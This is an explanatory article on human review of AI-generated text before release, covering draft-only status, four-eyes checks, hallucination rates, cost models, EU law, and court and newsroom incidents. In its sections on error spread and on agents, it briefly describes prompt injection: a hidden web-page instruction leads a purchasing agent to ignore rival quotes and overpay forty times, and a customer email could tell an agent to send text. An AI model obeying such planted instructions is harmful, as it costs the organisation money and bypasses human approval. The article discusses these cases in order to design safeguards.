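# Human review of AI-generated text before release: draft-only status, four-eyes checks, and unverified output in courts and customer service

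## What human-review rules require and which errors they are meant to stop

Human review of AI-generated text means that a person reads what a generative AI system has written, and can change or stop it, before it reaches a customer, a court or the public. These systems are large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which write by predicting the next word or part of a word from patterns in a vast body of existing text. They produce grammatical, confident prose on almost any subject, but what they write may be false, so many organisations require someone to check it first.

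An employee or an automated program sends the model a prompt, which is an instruction, often with documents attached. Many systems first search a database or the web and add the passages they find, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The model returns a draft, which someone may edit before it is emailed, filed in court or published on a website. A review rule applies at the release gate, the point where a draft needs approval before it can be released. The gate can be a "send" button that stays disabled until a reviewer approves the draft, or an office procedure that staff mostly follow.

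### Three rules and one letter

Suppose an electricity supplier uses a model to answer a customer who believes she has overpaid. The draft contains an apology, a refund of £84, a reference to one of the energy regulator's rules and a payment date. Without a review rule, the letter reaches her inbox within seconds.

Under draft-only status, the letter counts as unverified working material until a named person approves it. It can be kept in the case file and a colleague may rewrite it, but nobody may send it, and nobody should copy the £84 into the accounts. The rule sets no standard for how carefully the named person must check the letter, so they could approve it unread and still comply.

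A rule that requires one human reviewer means that a member of staff must read the letter and can correct it or hold it back. A proper review compares the letter with the customer's account, the company's refund policy and the regulator's actual rule. The signatory is the person whose name or approval releases the letter and who answers for it. The reviewer and the signatory are often the same person, but a head of customer service may well have her name on thousands of letters she has never seen.

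Under four-eyes review, two people must each check and approve a letter before it is sent. The second check is independent if the reviewer works from the account and the policy without seeing the first reviewer's result. A rule that only counts approvals also accepts a primed check, in which the second reviewer sees the first approval before starting.

Rules requiring human review before release predate AI. Banks have long used dual control, in which one clerk enters a payment and another releases it, to prevent theft as much as mistakes. FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokers, generally requires a qualified supervisor to approve a firm's advertising to retail investors before the firm uses it. Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to sign each pleading, certifying that the lawyer made a reasonable inquiry into its contents.

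AI regulation has borrowed the idea of human review from older settings such as banks and law firms. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper on the limits of review capacity, describes human review as a "load-bearing premise" of AI governance. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk systems, though an ordinary customer letter will usually fall outside that category. The US standards institute NIST asks organisations to define and document their oversight. A supervisor could ask a bank clerk or junior lawyer, who knew why they had written what they wrote, but the reviewer of an AI draft may be the first person to have thought about its contents.

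### Five kinds of error

Hallucination is the usual word for a model's false output, meaning content presented as fact although it is invented or unsupported. Specialists divide it into many types. In *LexAgentHallu*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) worked with practising lawyers to list 27 ways an AI legal assistant can go wrong, from giving a wrong deadline to confusing the parties. Five categories are enough for a reviewer.

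The most notorious error is the fabricated citation, a reference to a case, paper or other source that does not exist. In the 2023 New York case Mata v. Avianca, a lawyer's brief relied on "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", a decision that no court ever issued. There is a real case called Varghese v. China Shenghuo Pharmaceutical, on an unrelated matter, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The judge attached the fake opinion to his ruling as a warning, and both major US legal databases briefly included its text, with working links to other fake cases.

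A model can also cite a real source and misdescribe it. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an answer about SimpleQA, a set of test questions for chatbots. The answer correctly referenced a real paper but claimed that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge", when SimpleQA's creators wanted questions whose answers do not change over time.

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and published the results in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. One question was how many migrants reached the UK by small boat in the first half of 2026. On 4 August, Gemini gave a wrong figure, 12,210. According to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, the fact-checkers worked out that Gemini had taken the total up to 1 August, 14,526, and subtracted July's 2,316. The subtraction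 is correct, but the result includes arrivals on 1 August, which should not count towards a January to June total.

The electricity supplier's draft letter, for example, contains a promise the company never made: "We will credit your account within five working days." The company has no such policy, but the model produced the sentence because letters of this sort often include one like it.

The last type of error is omission. Rules on some matters differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, but Full Fact found that several models gave a single answer as if it applied everywhere. Every sentence in such an answer may be true for one part of the UK, but the answer leaves out the caveat that readers in other parts need.

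Very little of this shows on the page:

| Error | What the page shows | What settles the matter |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | A normal-looking reference | A search for the source |
| Real source misdescribed | A normal-looking reference | The relevant passage of the source |
| Wrong figure | Nothing, unless the text contradicts itself | The original data, with dates and units |
| Promise never made | A sentence that commits the organisation | The policy, or a person with authority to promise |
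| Omission | Nothing | The source or case file, read for what the text lacks |

A promise is partly detectable from the letter alone, because an alert reader will at least notice that the company is committing itself. Omissions are the hardest to catch because there is no sentence to check, so the reviewer has to start from the source and work out what the letter should include.

Reading a cited source, rather than just confirming that it exists, matters more as AI tools improve. Fan and colleagues tested models with and without web search on questions about research papers, counting claims whose reference failed separately from claims whose content the source did not support. For Claude Opus 4.5, web search cut reference failures from 38.6% to 7.0% of claims and content failures from 83.9% to 29.5%. For GPT-5.2 in its "thinking" mode, it cut reference failures from 28.1% to 6.4%, but content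 failures only from 73.8% to 51.6%. So a reviewer who only confirms that each source exists is checking for the error that web search has already made less common. But reading is slow, and two postgraduate students took around ten hours to check just over 120 such claims for the same paper.

A correct conclusion can also hide bad support. In *GANDR*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) put 185 legal questions to several AI systems built on the same fairly small model. With a plain prompt, 57.3% of answers reached the right conclusion, but only 38.4% did so with citations that all led back to a passage the system had been given. Some answers failed only because the citation was missing or malformed. An experienced lawyer who agrees with a conclusion has little reason to open the sources cited for it.

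### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The concern long predates chatbots. Naito cites Bainbridge's observation that automation leaves people with the tasks they do worst, which are watching a system that usually works and stepping in when it fails in an unfamiliar way. A reviewer who has approved forty good letters reasonably expects the next one to be good. When errors are rare, people check less and miss a disproportionate share of the errors that remain.

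Fluent text makes errors harder to catch. People tend to judge a statement true when it is easy to read, and a language model's sentences are easy to read whether or not they are accurate. A clerk who does not know the refund rule will usually write something vague about it, which gives a reviewer a reason to ask. A model's draft has no such vague passages. TRT Haber reports that Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, made the same complaint about the chatbots Full Fact tested, which gave answers in the same confident tone whether the answers were right or out of date.

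Polished writing may even mislead reviewers. Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates chatbots, asked four of them more than 3,100 questions about the news. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* quotes its conclusion that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were the most likely to contain buried factual errors. Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, so someone else needs to confirm the finding. If it holds, reviewers would do better to spend more time on polished drafts than on rough ones.

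Warning people that a text is AI-generated is not an obvious solution. In experiments that Naito cites, readers who saw the label "AI-generated" thought the content less accurate whether or not it was true. This general suspicion does not help them find specific errors. Having the system explain its output has also often failed to reduce automation bias. The important figure is the catch rate, the share of the errors in a text that a reviewer finds and corrects. An organisation can measure it by planting known mistakes, called seeded errors. Without a decent catch rate, the person who signs off on the text risks becoming what the scholar Madeleine Elish called a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a system they do not really control.

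### How often the tools err

The best-known figure for legal work, that AI research tools hallucinate between 17% and 33% of the time, is now out of date. It comes from *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), which tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. A preprint was already out in 2024, and LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) cautions that the products appear to have been older versions. People still quote the figure as current, as UNC Law Library did in June 2026.

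Newer figures range from about 1% to about 99%, mainly because researchers count different things. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) shows how much the unit matters. The study tested eight retrieval systems on questions about the EU's data protection regulation and a national civil code, and split each answer into individual claims. In the most reliable system, which used GPT-5, only 1.5% of claims about the data protection regulation lacked support. But answers contained about 18 claims on average, and 20.1% of them had at least one unsupported claim. On the civil code, the figures were 1.2% of claims and 8.3% of answers. The weakest systems, built on a small open model, had an unsupported claim in nearly half their answers.

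The good system's results are in some ways more worrying for a reviewer. Of its 14 faulty answers on the civil code, 11 contained a single unsupported claim among sound ones, a pattern that strongly favors automation bias.

Harder tests give much higher rates. On the legal questions in *HalluHard*, which Fan and colleagues built to be difficult, 33.0% of claims failed for Claude Opus 4.5 and 35.6% for GPT-5.2, both with web search. Newer models have since replaced both. Zhou and colleagues tested 18 AI legal agents and found at least one hallucination in 89% of runs for the best and 98.7% for the worst. However, their questions concern Chinese law, and they kept multiple-choice and similar items only if six other models had failed every attempt, so 89% is not the chance that an ordinary legal memo contains a mistake.

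Hallucination rates also differ by type of source. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), an annotator checked every law and precedent that models mentioned in their exam answers and found that 66.9% of the mentions of precedents were hallucinated, compared with 14.8% for laws. The models included older ones such as OpenAI's o3, so the rates have probably fallen, but the gap suggests that a reviewer short of time should check the cases before the statutes.

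Outside law, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* tests what models can recall with 6,000 expert questions in six fields. The top model in September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1, answered 67% correctly. The benchmark also has an index, scored from −100 to 100, that deducts points for wrong answers but not for refusals. The leading score on this index has risen from 4.8 when the benchmark came out to 44. The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is easy to misread because it is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. A model with 67% accuracy and a "hallucination rate" of 50% would give a wrong answer to about one question in six.

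The Straits Times reports that Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of answers about elections. An October 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC found a major problem in 45% of AI assistants' answers about the news, and missing or misleading citations in almost a third, according to SUCCESS's *How to Fact-Check Chatbot Answers Without Slowing Down Work*. Full Fact got reliable answers to many of its questions, but found that the same chatbot could be right one day and wrong the next. Asked when England last won a major football trophy, several models correctly answered 2025 on some days but wrongly answered 2022 on others. An organisation therefore cannot approve a prompt once and trust all its later answers.

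People also make mistakes. In July 2025, Vals AI's *VLAIR* study gave 200 US legal research questions to four AI products and to practising lawyers working without AI. The products scored between 78% and 81% for accuracy. On the overall score, which also covered the quality of sources and presentation, the products got 74% to 78% and the lawyers 69%. The lawyers did better on four of the ten question types. Vendors could withdraw before publication, so the published results may overstate how well such products perform. Vals AI attributes part of the lawyers' lower score to their shorter answers, which may have left out elements that the reference answers contained.

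## Deciding which output must be reviewed before release

Few organisations have the staff to check everything their models write, so they need to decide which text is worth reviewing. For each type of text, they can have someone approve every item before release, check a sample after release, or check nothing and wait for complaints.

Checking a sample of letters after release is mainly useful for estimating how often the model errs and for catching recurring mistakes. It does little for a customer who received a wrong letter, since she may have acted on it before anyone checks. If staff check 300 randomly chosen letters and find no errors, they can be about 95% confident that no more than 1% of letters contain an error, assuming they would have noticed any. Staff who miss two out of three errors will report an error rate a third of the true one.

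Which output needs review depends partly on how much harm an error would do and whether anyone could undo it. If the electricity supplier refunds £84 instead of £48, it can correct the next bill. If it wrongly tells a customer who uses a ventilator at home that a planned power cut will not affect her street, the correction may come too late. It also matters who relies on the text. An engineer will probably spot a silly mistake in the notes of her own meeting, but most customers cannot tell whether a letter describes the regulator's rule correctly. Some errors are much easier to find than others. A reviewer can compare a refund with the account in a minute, but may have to read the whole file to find a missing caveat. Volume matters too, because a team that can properly review ten letters a day cannot properly review ten thousand.

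For the supplier, a reasonable set of choices might be:

| Text | Main risk | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Notes of a meeting, for those who attended | Small errors that readers will notice | No review |
| Replies about office opening hours | Small errors, repeated many times | Sampling after release |
| Letter granting or refusing a refund | Lost money, or a promise that binds the company | Approval, if reviewers catch enough errors to justify the cost |
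| Standard paragraph for thousands of letters | One error copied into all of them | Approval |
| Power-cut notice to a customer on a ventilator | Injury or death | Approval, whatever it costs |

### The break-even rule

The refund letter is the hard case, and a simple rule helps with it. Review before release pays when

p × c × L > R

where p is the chance that a text contains a material error (one that would cause a loss), c is the catch rate, L is the average loss if the error gets out, and R is the cost of reviewing one text.

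In a hypothetical case, 2% of refund letters contain a material error, each error costs £500 on average, and a review costs £3 of staff time. Without review, the expected loss is £10 a letter, so a reviewer must catch 30% of the errors for the company to break even. Catching a third saves £3.33 a letter, slightly more than the review costs. Catching a tenth saves only £1, and the company would do better to spend the £3 on something else.

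Over 10,000 letters, the better reviewer costs £30,000 and prevents about £33,300 of losses. The review is therefore worth paying for, even though about 133 of the 200 faulty letters still reach customers.

The £3 review cost is probably too low. At £30 an hour, it pays for six minutes of checking. The students who checked claims about research papers for Fan and colleagues needed roughly five minutes per claim, and the refund letter has at least four things to check: an amount, a rule, a date and a promise. Customer accounts are easier to look up than research papers, but if each check still took five minutes, those four checks would take 20 minutes and cost £10. That equals the entire expected loss, so even a perfect reviewer would only break even.

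If a better model cut the error rate to 0.5%, the expected loss would be £2.50 a letter, and a £3 review would cost more than it could save. Automation bias would probably also lower the share of errors that reviewers catch. An organisation should therefore redo the calculation when it changes models, though it may also have started using the model for riskier letters.

### When one error spreads

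The break-even rule treats each letter separately, so its result doesn't depend on volume. Twice as many letters means twice the cost and twice the benefit. The rule is wrong if one mistake can cause others. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) give a hypothetical example of an AI agent, a program that can take actions as well as write, which orders supplies for a manufacturer. It reads a seller's web page containing a hidden instruction to ignore a rival's quotes, and it pays 20% above the market price forty times before the monthly review. A clerk who misread the page would probably have placed one bad order.

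Their textbook offers a model of the problem. If an agent takes a share a of its actions without review, the expected cost per action is

T(a) = R(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

where R is again the cost of a review, h is the expected harm from one unreviewed action (p × L in the break-even rule), and β measures how far errors spread. If β is zero, the answer is all or nothing: review everything when h exceeds R, and otherwise review nothing. This is the break-even rule with a catch rate of 100%, because the model assumes that a reviewed action does no harm. That is a generous assumption, and a realistic catch rate would make review less attractive.

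If errors do spread, some review can pay even when h is below R. The cheapest unreviewed share is then (R − h) / 2βh, up to a maximum of 1. With β at 1.5 and h at 80% of the cost of review, the agent should act alone only 8% of the time. With h at 30%, it should act alone 78% of the time. (The book describes this second case as harm of "a third" of the review cost, but its own formula gives 67% for exactly a third.)

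Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has estimated these parameters, so an organisation cannot look up its own β. The model can still help it decide what to review first. In text, errors spread through anything that later drafts copy or rely on, such as templates, help pages and case notes. If the supplier can review only a few things properly, the standard paragraph explaining the regulator's refund rule is a better choice than any individual letter.

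### Losses that are easy to leave out

An average loss can hide rare disasters. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one letter in 100,000 contains a mistake, such as dangerous safety advice, that costs £1 million. This adds £10 to the expected loss per letter, as much as all the ordinary errors combined, yet a sample of 300 letters would almost certainly miss it. The average also offers little reassurance to a company that a single such mistake would bankrupt.

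The other problem is harm to third parties. If the supplier refunds a customer £84 too little and she never notices, it gains £84. A company that counts only its own losses will review too little, even if it estimates everything else well.

Cao (2026), in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, uses a similar inequality to explain why people stop checking. Cao mainly asks whether anyone can still tell work that took years of learning from cheap AI output. Checking is worthwhile when the checker's ability to distinguish the two kinds of work, multiplied by the difference in their value, exceeds the cost of the check. Cao argues that lawyers check AI-written briefs because courts punish those who do not. Cao infers this from the incentives, and some lawyers still file briefs that cite invented cases.

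Academic reviewers face no comparable penalty for missing a false citation. Cao cites a report that found fabricated citations in at least 50 of 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. Each of those 50 had already been through three to five expert reviews. The reviewers could have looked up the references, but Cao points out that doing so for every paper is not feasible at the current volume. The lack of a penalty probably also makes reviewers less likely to check.

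### What EU law requires

Laws can require review even where an organisation's own calculations would not justify it, or reward those who carry it out. Court rules and financial regulation do this for particular professions, but four provisions of EU law apply more widely. None of the four requires a person to read every AI-written text before release.

Article 14 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, a category that depends largely on what the system is for. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to stop the system. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, overseers are also expected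 to remain aware of automation bias.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Legislators blamed late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

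Even then, Article 14 will not require anyone to approve each output. A bank could plausibly comply if its staff can override its credit-scoring system but read only a sample of the letters the system produces.

Article 14(5) is the closest the Act comes to four-eyes review. It covers remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This duty will also apply from December 2027. The text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya exempts systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate. This exemption could cover many of the systems for which a second check matters most.

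Article 14(5) does not cover text. It also does not guarantee an independent check, although the word "separately" suggests one. It does not forbid the second person from seeing the first person's answer, and the explanatory recital in Mishcon de Reya's copy of the Act allows the system's own operator to be one of the two people.

Article 50(4) has applied since 2 August 2026. An organisation that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI produced it. The organisation is exempt if the text has been through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it.

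Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), this exemption applies only if one or more people with relevant knowledge deliberately examine the substance and at least check the facts. A spell-check, a cursory approval, an automated review or simply having an editorial policy is not enough. If someone uses AI to make a substantive change after sign-off, the exemption lapses. The public should also be able to find out who holds editorial responsibility and how to contact them.

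These guidelines are not binding, however. In the communication approving their content on 20 July, the European Commission (2026) said they will apply only after it formally adopts them in all the EU's languages.

Article 50(4) does not require review, since a publisher can label the text instead. If the publisher chooses review, one reviewer is enough. The provision also leaves out a great deal of text. The European Commission counts investor information on a listed company's website as a matter of public interest, but excludes private correspondence, internal documents and most product descriptions. The supplier's refund letter therefore needs no label under Article 50(4), even if no one has read it.

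A separate provision, Article 50(1), requires that people using a chatbot be told they are dealing with AI. According to the European Commission, this requirement does not apply to replies that staff have properly reviewed and sent themselves, but it still applies when staff merely could have stepped in.

The labelling exemption also gives publishers a reason to review that has little to do with errors. Readers trust a text somewhat less when it is labelled "AI-generated", so a publisher may well pay for a review just to avoid the label. The publisher gets the same benefit whether the reviewer catches most of the errors or very few, as long as the review meets the legal standard.

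Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows fully automated decisions when they are necessary for a contract, when the law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or when the person has explicitly consented. Darapaneni and colleagues are therefore stricter than the law requires when they treat Article 22 as a hard limit in their model, so that a person must review every decision with such effects whatever the cost. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the decision, but this may happen only after the letter has arrived.

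Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions, not the text that announces them. If a supplier's clerk decides to disconnect a customer and a model writes the letter, Article 22 does not require anyone to check the letter for errors such as a wrong date. If a model makes the decision and a clerk approves it unread, Article 22 may still apply, because European data protection authorities do not accept a token approval as human involvement. They expect the person involved to have the authority and competence to change the decision.

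## Keeping AI output as a draft until someone approves it

Once an organisation has decided that a text needs approval, it has to make sure the text cannot leave early. Draft-only status does this by giving every text a state, which determines what staff and software may do with it. Four states are enough for most purposes:

| State | Who may move the text on | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | The employee who asked for it | The prompt, the model, any documents attached, the exact text |
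| Under review | The reviewer | The reviewer's name, the sources used, any corrections |
| Approved | The signatory, or software acting on the approval | Who approved which version, and when |
| Released | Nobody, because errors now need a correction | The recipient, the time, the version sent |

The electricity supplier's refund letter is a draft when the model finishes writing it. A clerk passes it to a reviewer, who compares it with the account, corrects the amount from £84 to £48 and approves it. The mail system then sends it. If the reviewer rejects the letter, the clerk rewrites it and submits it again. Nobody, including the head of customer service, should be able to send a letter that has not been reviewed.

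An approval should cover one exact version of the text. If a colleague asks the model to make an approved letter sound warmer, the model may also change the payment date, and the letter would then go out with a date the reviewer never saw. Any edit should therefore send the letter back to review. Software can enforce this by computing a hash of the approved text, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character, and refusing to send any text whose hash differs. An approved text can also become outdated before it is sent, as when a letter promising payment "by Friday" sits in a queue until Monday.

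The approval record lets the supplier find every letter that used the same faulty paragraph. It is much weaker as proof that the reviewer read each letter carefully. Forty approvals in four minutes are strong evidence of carelessness, but forty in four hours don't show whether the reviewer spent that time reading or doing something else.

In August 2023, the Associated Press (AP) told its staff to treat any AI output as "unvetted source material" and said they did not use ChatGPT to create publishable content. This was stricter than ordinary draft-only status, because reporters could consult the output but had to write the published words themselves. AP's *Updates to generative AI standards* later allowed draft-only experiments with Spanish translations, story summaries and headlines, in which a model writes the text and a staff member reviews it and edits it where necessary before release.

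### Draft replies to patients

*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar system that doctors at UC San Diego Health used in a 2023 pilot. When a patient wrote about a refill, a test result, paperwork or a general question, a model drafted a reply, usually within a minute. The doctor could click "Start with Draft" or "Start Blank Reply". Neither button sent anything, so the doctor still had to finish the message and send it.

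The blank reply is useful because a draft can steer the doctor towards an answer she would not have chosen. One draft told a patient with elbow pain that an x-ray or physical therapy might be necessary, although clinical advice was outside the tool's scope. The doctor kept only the opening pleasantry about the patient's knee, and wrote that x-rays were unlikely to show much without an injury and that she would rather examine the elbow first. Another draft offered to prescribe a new dose of a drug, but the doctor instead raised concerns about its strength and side effects and asked what the patient thought. These doctors clearly read their drafts, but a few examples are not enough to tell how often others did. The pilot found no significant saving in the time doctors spent replying.

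By default, the reply also told the patient that part of it "was generated automatically and was reviewed and edited by" the named doctor. But one unedited draft that Tai-Seale and colleagues reproduce already contains this line, naming an employee of Epic, the company that makes the record system. The software had added the line before anyone reviewed the draft. A doctor who sent such a draft unchanged would presumably still have told the patient that it had been reviewed and edited. The software should add the line only when the doctor approves the reply, and should include "edited" only if the doctor changed something. Epic may have changed this since 2023.

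The system's access log is better evidence than the line. It recorded when a doctor selected a message, started a reply and sent it, so a hospital could look for long drafts that doctors sent within seconds. It could not show whether a doctor who spent a full minute on a reply had checked the dose.

### Labels, policies and technical blocks

The easiest way to enforce draft-only status is to put a label such as "DRAFT: NOT CHECKED" at the top of the page. The label helps a colleague who comes across the file, but it does nothing if nobody reads the page, and it is lost when someone copies a paragraph into an email.

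Greenberg Traurig's *Three Strikes And You're Out* (2026) describes a brief in the LiveVideo case, in a federal court in New York, that still contained a chatbot's introduction to its own work: "Here's a revised and more coherent version of the text". The brief also had incomplete sentences and random quotations from irrelevant cases. In August 2025, Magistrate Judge Moses cited the leftover sentence as a telltale sign of AI drafting. Almost anyone who had read the brief before filing would have seen that it was unfinished.

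A written policy can do more than a label because it can forbid certain uses of AI and specify what a reviewer must check, but it works only if people know and follow it. In February 2026, the technology news site Ars Technica retracted an article containing quotations that an AI tool had invented. Its *Editor's Note* (2026) acknowledges that publishing them was inconsistent with the site's written AI policy.

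Two US federal judges had a similar experience in 2025. On 30 June, the chambers of Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey issued an opinion in a securities case against the drug company CorMedix. According to Senator Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, the defendants complained that the opinion attributed two quotes to them that nobody alleged they had made. The opinion stood for about three weeks, until defence lawyers pointed out the errors. In a letter to the courts' administrative office, Neals (2025) wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission and without telling anyone. His chambers had banned such use, but only verbally.

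On 20 July, Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi issued a temporary order pausing a state law against diversity programmes in public schools (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*). Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. The errors in the two judges' orders included misquoted state law and references to people who did not appear in the case (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*).

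Both chambers normally put every draft through several levels of review, including software that checks citations. Both judges wrote that an early draft was posted to the public docket before this review. More careful reviewers would therefore have made no difference.

The judges' remedies only partly address this. Wingate now has a second law clerk independently review every draft before he sees it, and staff print each cited case from the Westlaw database and attach it to the final draft. The second clerk can help only if she receives the draft. The printouts may be the more useful change, because a draft without them is visibly unfinished. Neals put his ban in writing and strengthened his review procedure. Neither judge mentions changing who can place an order on the docket, although both drafts got out at that step.

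The ban also has problems. The intern had already broken a ban, along with the law school's policy. David Kemp, who teaches generative AI tools at Rutgers Law School, argues in Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* that students should learn how to use AI and when not to. The strongest reason to agree with him is that a ban gives people a motive to hide their use of AI, and nobody can hold AI output as a draft without knowing that it is AI output. Bans are also hard to define. Neals exempts ordinary research tools with AI built in, including his own citation checker. The courts' interim guidance, issued on 31 July 2025 after both orders, is more permissive. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) describes it as allowing experiments with AI while recommending that users independently verify all output.

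A technical block, such as a "send" button that stays disabled until someone approves the text, works even when staff forget the policy. But someone can approve a text without reading it. Staff can also get around the block by pasting the text into their personal email or using someone else's login.

A valid login does not show that its owner approved a filing. In the LiveVideo case, the plaintiff's lawyer had let others use his court filing credentials to file papers he had not written, reviewed or authorised, and the system accepted them because the credentials were valid. A stored electronic signature, which featured in Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority, creates much the same weakness. In LiveVideo, more motions with invented cases and leftover prompts were filed even after a $10,000 penalty, a disciplinary referral and an order restricting further motions. The lawyer admitted that he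 had not prepared, reviewed or filed at least one of these motions. In June 2026, Judge Ho awarded the defendants $85,056 in fees and costs, partly because the motions broke the earlier order and repeated arguments the court had already rejected.

Blocks can also be built into the drafting tool. Consumer Reports' *AI x Journalism Summit 2026* describes a session in which Dylan Freedman and James O'Toole of the New York Times presented tools designed to keep unsupported claims from looking like verified ones, with citations and source links built into the output. Such a tool might, for example, display a quotation only if it finds the exact words in the source. That would stop invented quotations, but probably not real ones taken out of context.

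For the refund letter, the supplier needs the block most, because it is the only one of these controls that works when nobody is thinking about the rules. The supplier still needs a policy that defines what the reviewer must check before clicking "approve", and a label for copies that leave the system.

### When the draft comes from another company

A company's controls do not cover text it buys from another company. In May 2025, the Chicago Sun-Times and the Philadelphia Inquirer distributed "Heat Index", a summer supplement with a list of 15 recommended books. Only five of the books existed, according to Connecticut Public (2025). The rest were invented, and many were attributed to well-known novelists such as Isabel Allende and Percival Everett.

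The newspapers had bought the supplement from King Features, a syndication company owned by the publisher Hearst. Bauder (2025) reports in *Newspaper fires writer who used AI to create a summer reading list* that the freelancer Marco Buscaglia admitted he had used AI for research and had not checked the results. King Features had a strict policy against AI-created material and said he had not disclosed that he used AI. It remained unclear who at King Features was supposed to edit his work.

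Nobody at Chicago Public Media, which owns the Sun-Times, reviewed the supplement. A spokesman said the company had assumed a newspaper publisher would have its own editorial process, according to 404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times*. The Inquirer's newsroom did not help produce the section, and the AI content broke company policy, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A syndicated supplement published in The Inquirer had AI-generated content* (2025). The text reached both papers as finished pages, so it looked already approved. A book blogger spotted the fake titles and posted the list on Instagram.

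The Sun-Times has since changed its rules. A spokesman said in Ragan's *Chicago Sun-Times learns artificial intelligence the hard way* that a new standards team and newsroom editors will review all licensed content, which must also state clearly where it came from. This is sensible, though it reduces the savings that make bought-in content attractive. A buyer could reasonably review less if the supplier provides a record of who checked the text and against which sources. Without that record, the buyer should treat the text as unreviewed.

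### Agents that can send, post or file

With an ordinary chatbot, someone has to copy the answer into an email and press "send". This step is a crude check before release, since it gives a person at least one chance to notice a problem. An agent with access to a mailbox, a website or a court filing account can write and release a text within seconds, before anyone knows it exists.

Labels help little here because no one sees them before release. An instruction such as "do not send anything without approval" is only a written policy, and models do not always follow instructions. A customer's email may also contain a hidden instruction telling the agent to send something, as the web page did to the purchasing agent in the textbook example.

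A safer design doesn't give the agent the power to send. The supplier can give it an account that only saves drafts and keep the sending credentials in a separate program. That program releases a letter only if its hash matches the hash of a version that a staff member approved. The agent must not be able to record approvals or log in as a reviewer, or it could approve its own work. The approval should also cover the recipient and any attachments, since an accurate letter about one customer's debts can do damage if it goes to another customer.

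An agent that cannot send email may still be able to fill in a web form, share a document with a customer or edit a public help page. The supplier should list every action the agent can take whose results outsiders can see, and require the same approval for each.

Some organisations release certain text, such as chatbot responses, without prior approval, because waiting for an editor would defeat the purpose of a chatbot. Poynter's *Template for a public newsroom generative AI policy* (2025) allows newsrooms to publish chatbot responses without prior human review if the tools have clear safeguards and are trained on verified material, and if editors monitor them regularly.

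## What one reviewer catches: the experimental evidence

Review before release reduces errors only if the reviewer finds them. In experiments, reviewers have caught between a quarter and four-fifths of errors, depending largely on the type of error. Some also changed correct answers to wrong ones, and ended up no more accurate than if they had accepted every answer.

Whether review works depends on what it is compared with. An electricity supplier that already uses a model to write letters needs to know whether reviewed letters contain fewer errors than the same letters sent without review. A supplier still choosing between the model and its clerks needs to compare reviewed AI letters with letters the clerks write alone. A regulator wants to know whether compulsory review works better than letting staff decide whether to review.

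Some studies compare AI output that a person has reviewed with output nobody has read, though mostly for short answers rather than letters or legal briefs. Researchers have often compared people working with and without AI, mainly on decisions such as medical diagnoses. Nobody appears to have run a trial comparing compulsory review with voluntary review.

### Doctors and faulty drafts

Biro and colleagues ran the experiment closest to a real release gate and published it in npj Digital Medicine in April 2025. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, they gave 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply, to 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore-Washington area. The doctors could edit each reply before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained planted errors.

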